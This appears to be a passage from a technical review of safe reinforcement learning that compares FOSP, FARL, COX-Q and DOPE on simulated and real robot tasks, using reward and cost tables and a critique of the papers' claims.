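| Task | Before fine-tuning (reward / cost) | After 500,000 online steps (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 / 1.4 | 21.5 / 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 / 9.5 | 18.1 / 2.1 |
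| PointPush1 | 4.0 / 18.1 | 13.2 / 0.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 0.23 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 / 1.6 | 14.5 / 0.07 |

FOSP's reward rose and its cost fell in every task, but its final cost did not reach zero in any of them. A planning version of SafeDreamer, trained only online for 500,000 steps, earned less reward than FOSP in all five tasks and had an average cost of 1.77, compared with FOSP's 0.54. However, FOSP had also trained offline for a million steps beforehand. Two older constrained learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, still had average costs of 51.8 and 27.7 after ten million steps.

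Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned FOSP on a real Franka robot arm, which had to touch a target without hitting any obstacles. The dataset contained 200 trajectories recorded by a person steering the arm, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them. The new tasks changed the shape of the obstacles or the target, or added obstacles. Each pair of figures below gives the success rate and the collision rate over 20 tests, as percentages.

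| New task | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 / 50 | 45 / 40 | 65 / 20 |
| 2 | 30 / 50 | 35 / 45 | 60 / 30 |
| 3 | 20 / 60 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 20 |

Across the three tasks, the arm collided in 32 of 60 tests before fine-tuning, 25 of 60 during it and 14 of 60 afterwards. Forty updates on a real robot more than halved the number of tests with collisions, but the arm still hit an obstacle in almost a quarter of the final tests. These figures are hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' claim that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero violations. On the arm, they compared FOSP with SafeDreamer only through example runs, so the size of any advantage there is unknown.

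### FARL and the recovery policy

FOSP's frozen policy was trained for the same task as the new policy. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, instead train a separate policy solely to avoid failures. Their method, FARL, targets failures that require a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

Before online learning, FARL trains three components. A task policy learns from demonstrations of the task, and a recovery policy learns from demonstrations of how to get away from near-failures. A world model, trained on successes and failures, predicts what will happen over the next few steps. Online, the world model calculates the following sum for each action that the task policy proposes:

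C_H = c_t + γ_risk c_{t+1} + … + γ_risk^H c_{t+H}

where each c is the predicted probability of failure at that step. If the sum is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. With predictions of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 and a discount of 0.9, for example, the sum is 0.41, which would trigger recovery at a threshold of 0.3. Only the task policy continues to learn. The recovery policy and the world model stay frozen, so the agent can't unlearn its caution, but it also can't learn to recognise new kinds of failure.

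To test this, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to push or hit an object without losing it over a boundary or causing a collision. They compared FARL with Uni-O4, the reward-only offline-to-online method it builds on. Over a million online steps, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average and a similar or higher return. They also fine-tuned the same offline policy with three constrained learners: PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO.

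| Task | FARL's failed episodes | Failed episodes with a simpler failure predictor | FARL's return | Best return of the three constrained learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 4,594 | 421 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,277 | 693 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,220 | 269 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 1,227 | 544 |

The constrained learners did poorly despite careful tuning. This is further evidence, from different algorithms and tasks than the BallCircle results, that offline policies transfer badly to constrained learning. Li and colleagues suggest that the new objectives move the policy away from what it learned offline, but they did not test this. The comparison gives only returns for these learners, so it doesn't show whether they failed less often.

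FARL still failed hundreds or thousands of times, not counting the failures in its training data. Li and colleagues collected these failures by running the offline policy with added noise and recording 20,000 to 200,000 steps per task.

The experiments on a real Franka arm covered three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing it past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Each method trained for 50 episodes per task. The paper reports 73.1% fewer failures than with Uni-O4 and an 11.3% improvement in performance. The failure count is the number of steps spent in failure, so one long failure can count several times. It excludes failures that an operator caused on purpose while recording demonstrations.

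| Task | Uni-O4's return, before and after | FARL's return, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Push around a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Push past a moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Kick a ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The 11.3% is FARL's average gain from fine-tuning, not its lead over Uni-O4, which gained about 15% on average but started lower. FARL finished ahead in two tasks, where the standard deviations were around 80 to 100, and slightly behind in the third. The real-robot results therefore support the claim of fewer failures better than any claim of higher returns.

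Li and colleagues also prove that recovery actions speed up learning. Replacing risky actions improves the policy by at least about

p δ (1 − ε)

more than ordinary training, where p is how often the task policy proposes a risky action and ε is how often the recovery policy fails to provide a safe one. The remaining symbol, δ, is the amount by which safe actions are better than risky ones for the task itself. The theorem assumes that δ is positive.

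This is reasonable in FailureBench, where pushing the object over the boundary also ruins the task, but it removes the conflict between reward and cost that makes constraints difficult. In BallCircle, the path with the highest reward runs partly outside the safety zone, so risky actions can yield more reward than safe ones and δ can be negative. A recovery policy would then make the agent safer but lower its reward, and the theorem would not apply. The proof also requires the recovery policy's safe actions to be about as useful as the average safe action. The assumptions don't ensure this, because an action such as backing away from an object can be safe without moving the object to its target.

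### Limiting cost while collecting data

FARL corrects risky actions after the policy proposes them. Li and colleagues at Delft University of Technology instead built the safety limit into exploration. Their method, COX-Q, trains from scratch rather than from an offline policy. Like SAC-Lag, it learns from a replay buffer, so the policy that collects data can differ from the one it is training. An earlier exploration method, optimistic actor-critic, shifts each action towards higher values of an optimistic reward estimate. COX-Q controls both the direction and the size of this shift.

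If the predicted future cost is within the limit, COX-Q chooses its direction from the reward estimate alone. If not, it starts from the usual Lagrangian direction and finds the closest direction that neither lowers the estimated reward nor raises the estimated cost.

The size of the shift is then

min( η, (d − Q_c) / s )

where η is the largest shift allowed, d − Q_c is the predicted room below the limit, and s is the rise in predicted cost per unit of shift. With a limit of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and a rise of 4 per unit, the agent may shift its action by at most 0.5. If the predicted cost is already above the limit and the shift would raise it further, there is no shift. If the shift lowers the cost, the agent can make it in full. COX-Q also reduces η when recent episodes have cost too much.

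COX-Q kept training costs near or below the limit on four simulated running robots, especially in the middle and later stages. It made little difference in navigation tasks with sparse costs, where the critics underestimated cost early on and the agent exceeded the limit in both training and tests. Fine-tuning might avoid this early underestimation if it started with an accurate offline cost critic, but no one has tested COX-Q that way.

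In a driving simulator, they counted how often the car crashed or left the road during 512,000 steps of training and in tests of the final policy. The table adds up the counts from the three traffic scenarios, with 2,000 test drives each. CAL is the method by Wu and colleagues that raises cost estimates when its critics disagree. ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost incurred during training, and CPPO-PID learns only from the current policy's steps.

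| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test drives |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | 14,179 | 918 |
| SAC-Lag | 5,290 | 288 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 |

COX-Q produced the safest final policies, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. Which method is safer overall depends on how much the car will be driven. COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events in training, which its safer driving would offset after about 33,000 drives. Each method ran only once, so the exact figure is uncertain. The training counts also exclude the first 5,120 steps, when the policies had learned the least.

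### Guarantees from a known safe policy

None of the methods above guarantees that the agent stays within the limit during training. Theory offers such a guarantee if the agent starts with a policy that is known to be safe. DOPE, the algorithm by Bura and colleagues, is an example. It works under four main assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Every episode has the same number of steps, H.
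- The agent has a baseline policy whose expected cost d_b is below the limit d.
- The agent knows the value of d_b.

At first, DOPE only runs the baseline policy and counts what happens after each action. Once it has enough data, it chooses a new policy before each episode by solving an optimisation problem. In this problem, it uses a pessimistic cost for each state and action:

estimated cost + β + H β_p

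Here β reflects uncertainty about the cost and β_p uncertainty about the next state. Both shrink as the agent gathers data, roughly halving each time the number of observations quadruples. A policy qualifies only if its total pessimistic cost is within the limit.

Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so DOPE is optimistic about reward. It adds the bonus

(3 β + H β_p) × H / (d − d_b)

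to the estimated reward of each state and action. DOPE is also optimistic about the environment. Among all transition probabilities consistent with the data, it plans with the most favourable ones. Bura and colleagues prove that the pessimistic cost makes up for any error this causes in the predicted cost.

With high probability, every policy that DOPE runs during learning then has an expected cost within the limit. DOPE's total loss of return relative to the best safe policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends towards zero.

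In small simulations, DOPE never violated the constraint, while OptCMDP, which is not pessimistic about cost, violated it substantially. OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm that is pessimistic about cost and optimistic only about reward, was also safe. But it kept choosing the baseline policy for long periods, much like the stagnation seen in fine-tuning.

The guarantee bounds expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the limit. It also can't rule out forbidden events. That would require a limit of zero, which is impossible because the baseline's cost has to be strictly below the limit and can't be negative.

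The initial phase with the baseline policy is the main practical obstacle. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about

S² A H⁴ / (d − d_b)²

episodes with S states and A actions. One of the test problems had 3 states, 2 actions and 6 steps per episode, with a limit of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6, which gives about 4,000 episodes. BallCircle has infinitely many states. Even if 1,000 states and 10 actions were enough to describe it, the formula would give about 200 trillion episodes for CPQ's offline policy, with its cost of 11 and limit of 20. In CarRun, CPQ's policy had a cost of 72 and could not serve as a baseline at all.

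DOPE's combination of optimism and pessimism may be more useful for fine-tuning than the theorem. DOPE is optimistic about the reward of an unfamiliar action, but takes the action only if a pessimistic estimate of the total cost is within the limit. Marvel's retrained critics tend to be over-optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which speeds up fine-tuning, but its controller can respond only after the cost has risen. COX-Q falls between the two because it checks predicted cost before acting, but uses the critics' average estimate instead of a pessimistic one.

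The version of Marvel that retrained only the reward critic was close to DOPE's combination because it kept CPQ's pessimistic cost critic, yet it failed to control the cost in CarRun. A likely reason is that CPQ's pessimism differs from DOPE's. DOPE's penalty depends on how often the agent has tried each action, so it shrinks with experience, and with high probability the penalized cost estimate is at least the true cost. CPQ's penalty does not depend on how dangerous an unfamiliar action is, and it does not correct cost predictions that are too low for familiar actions.
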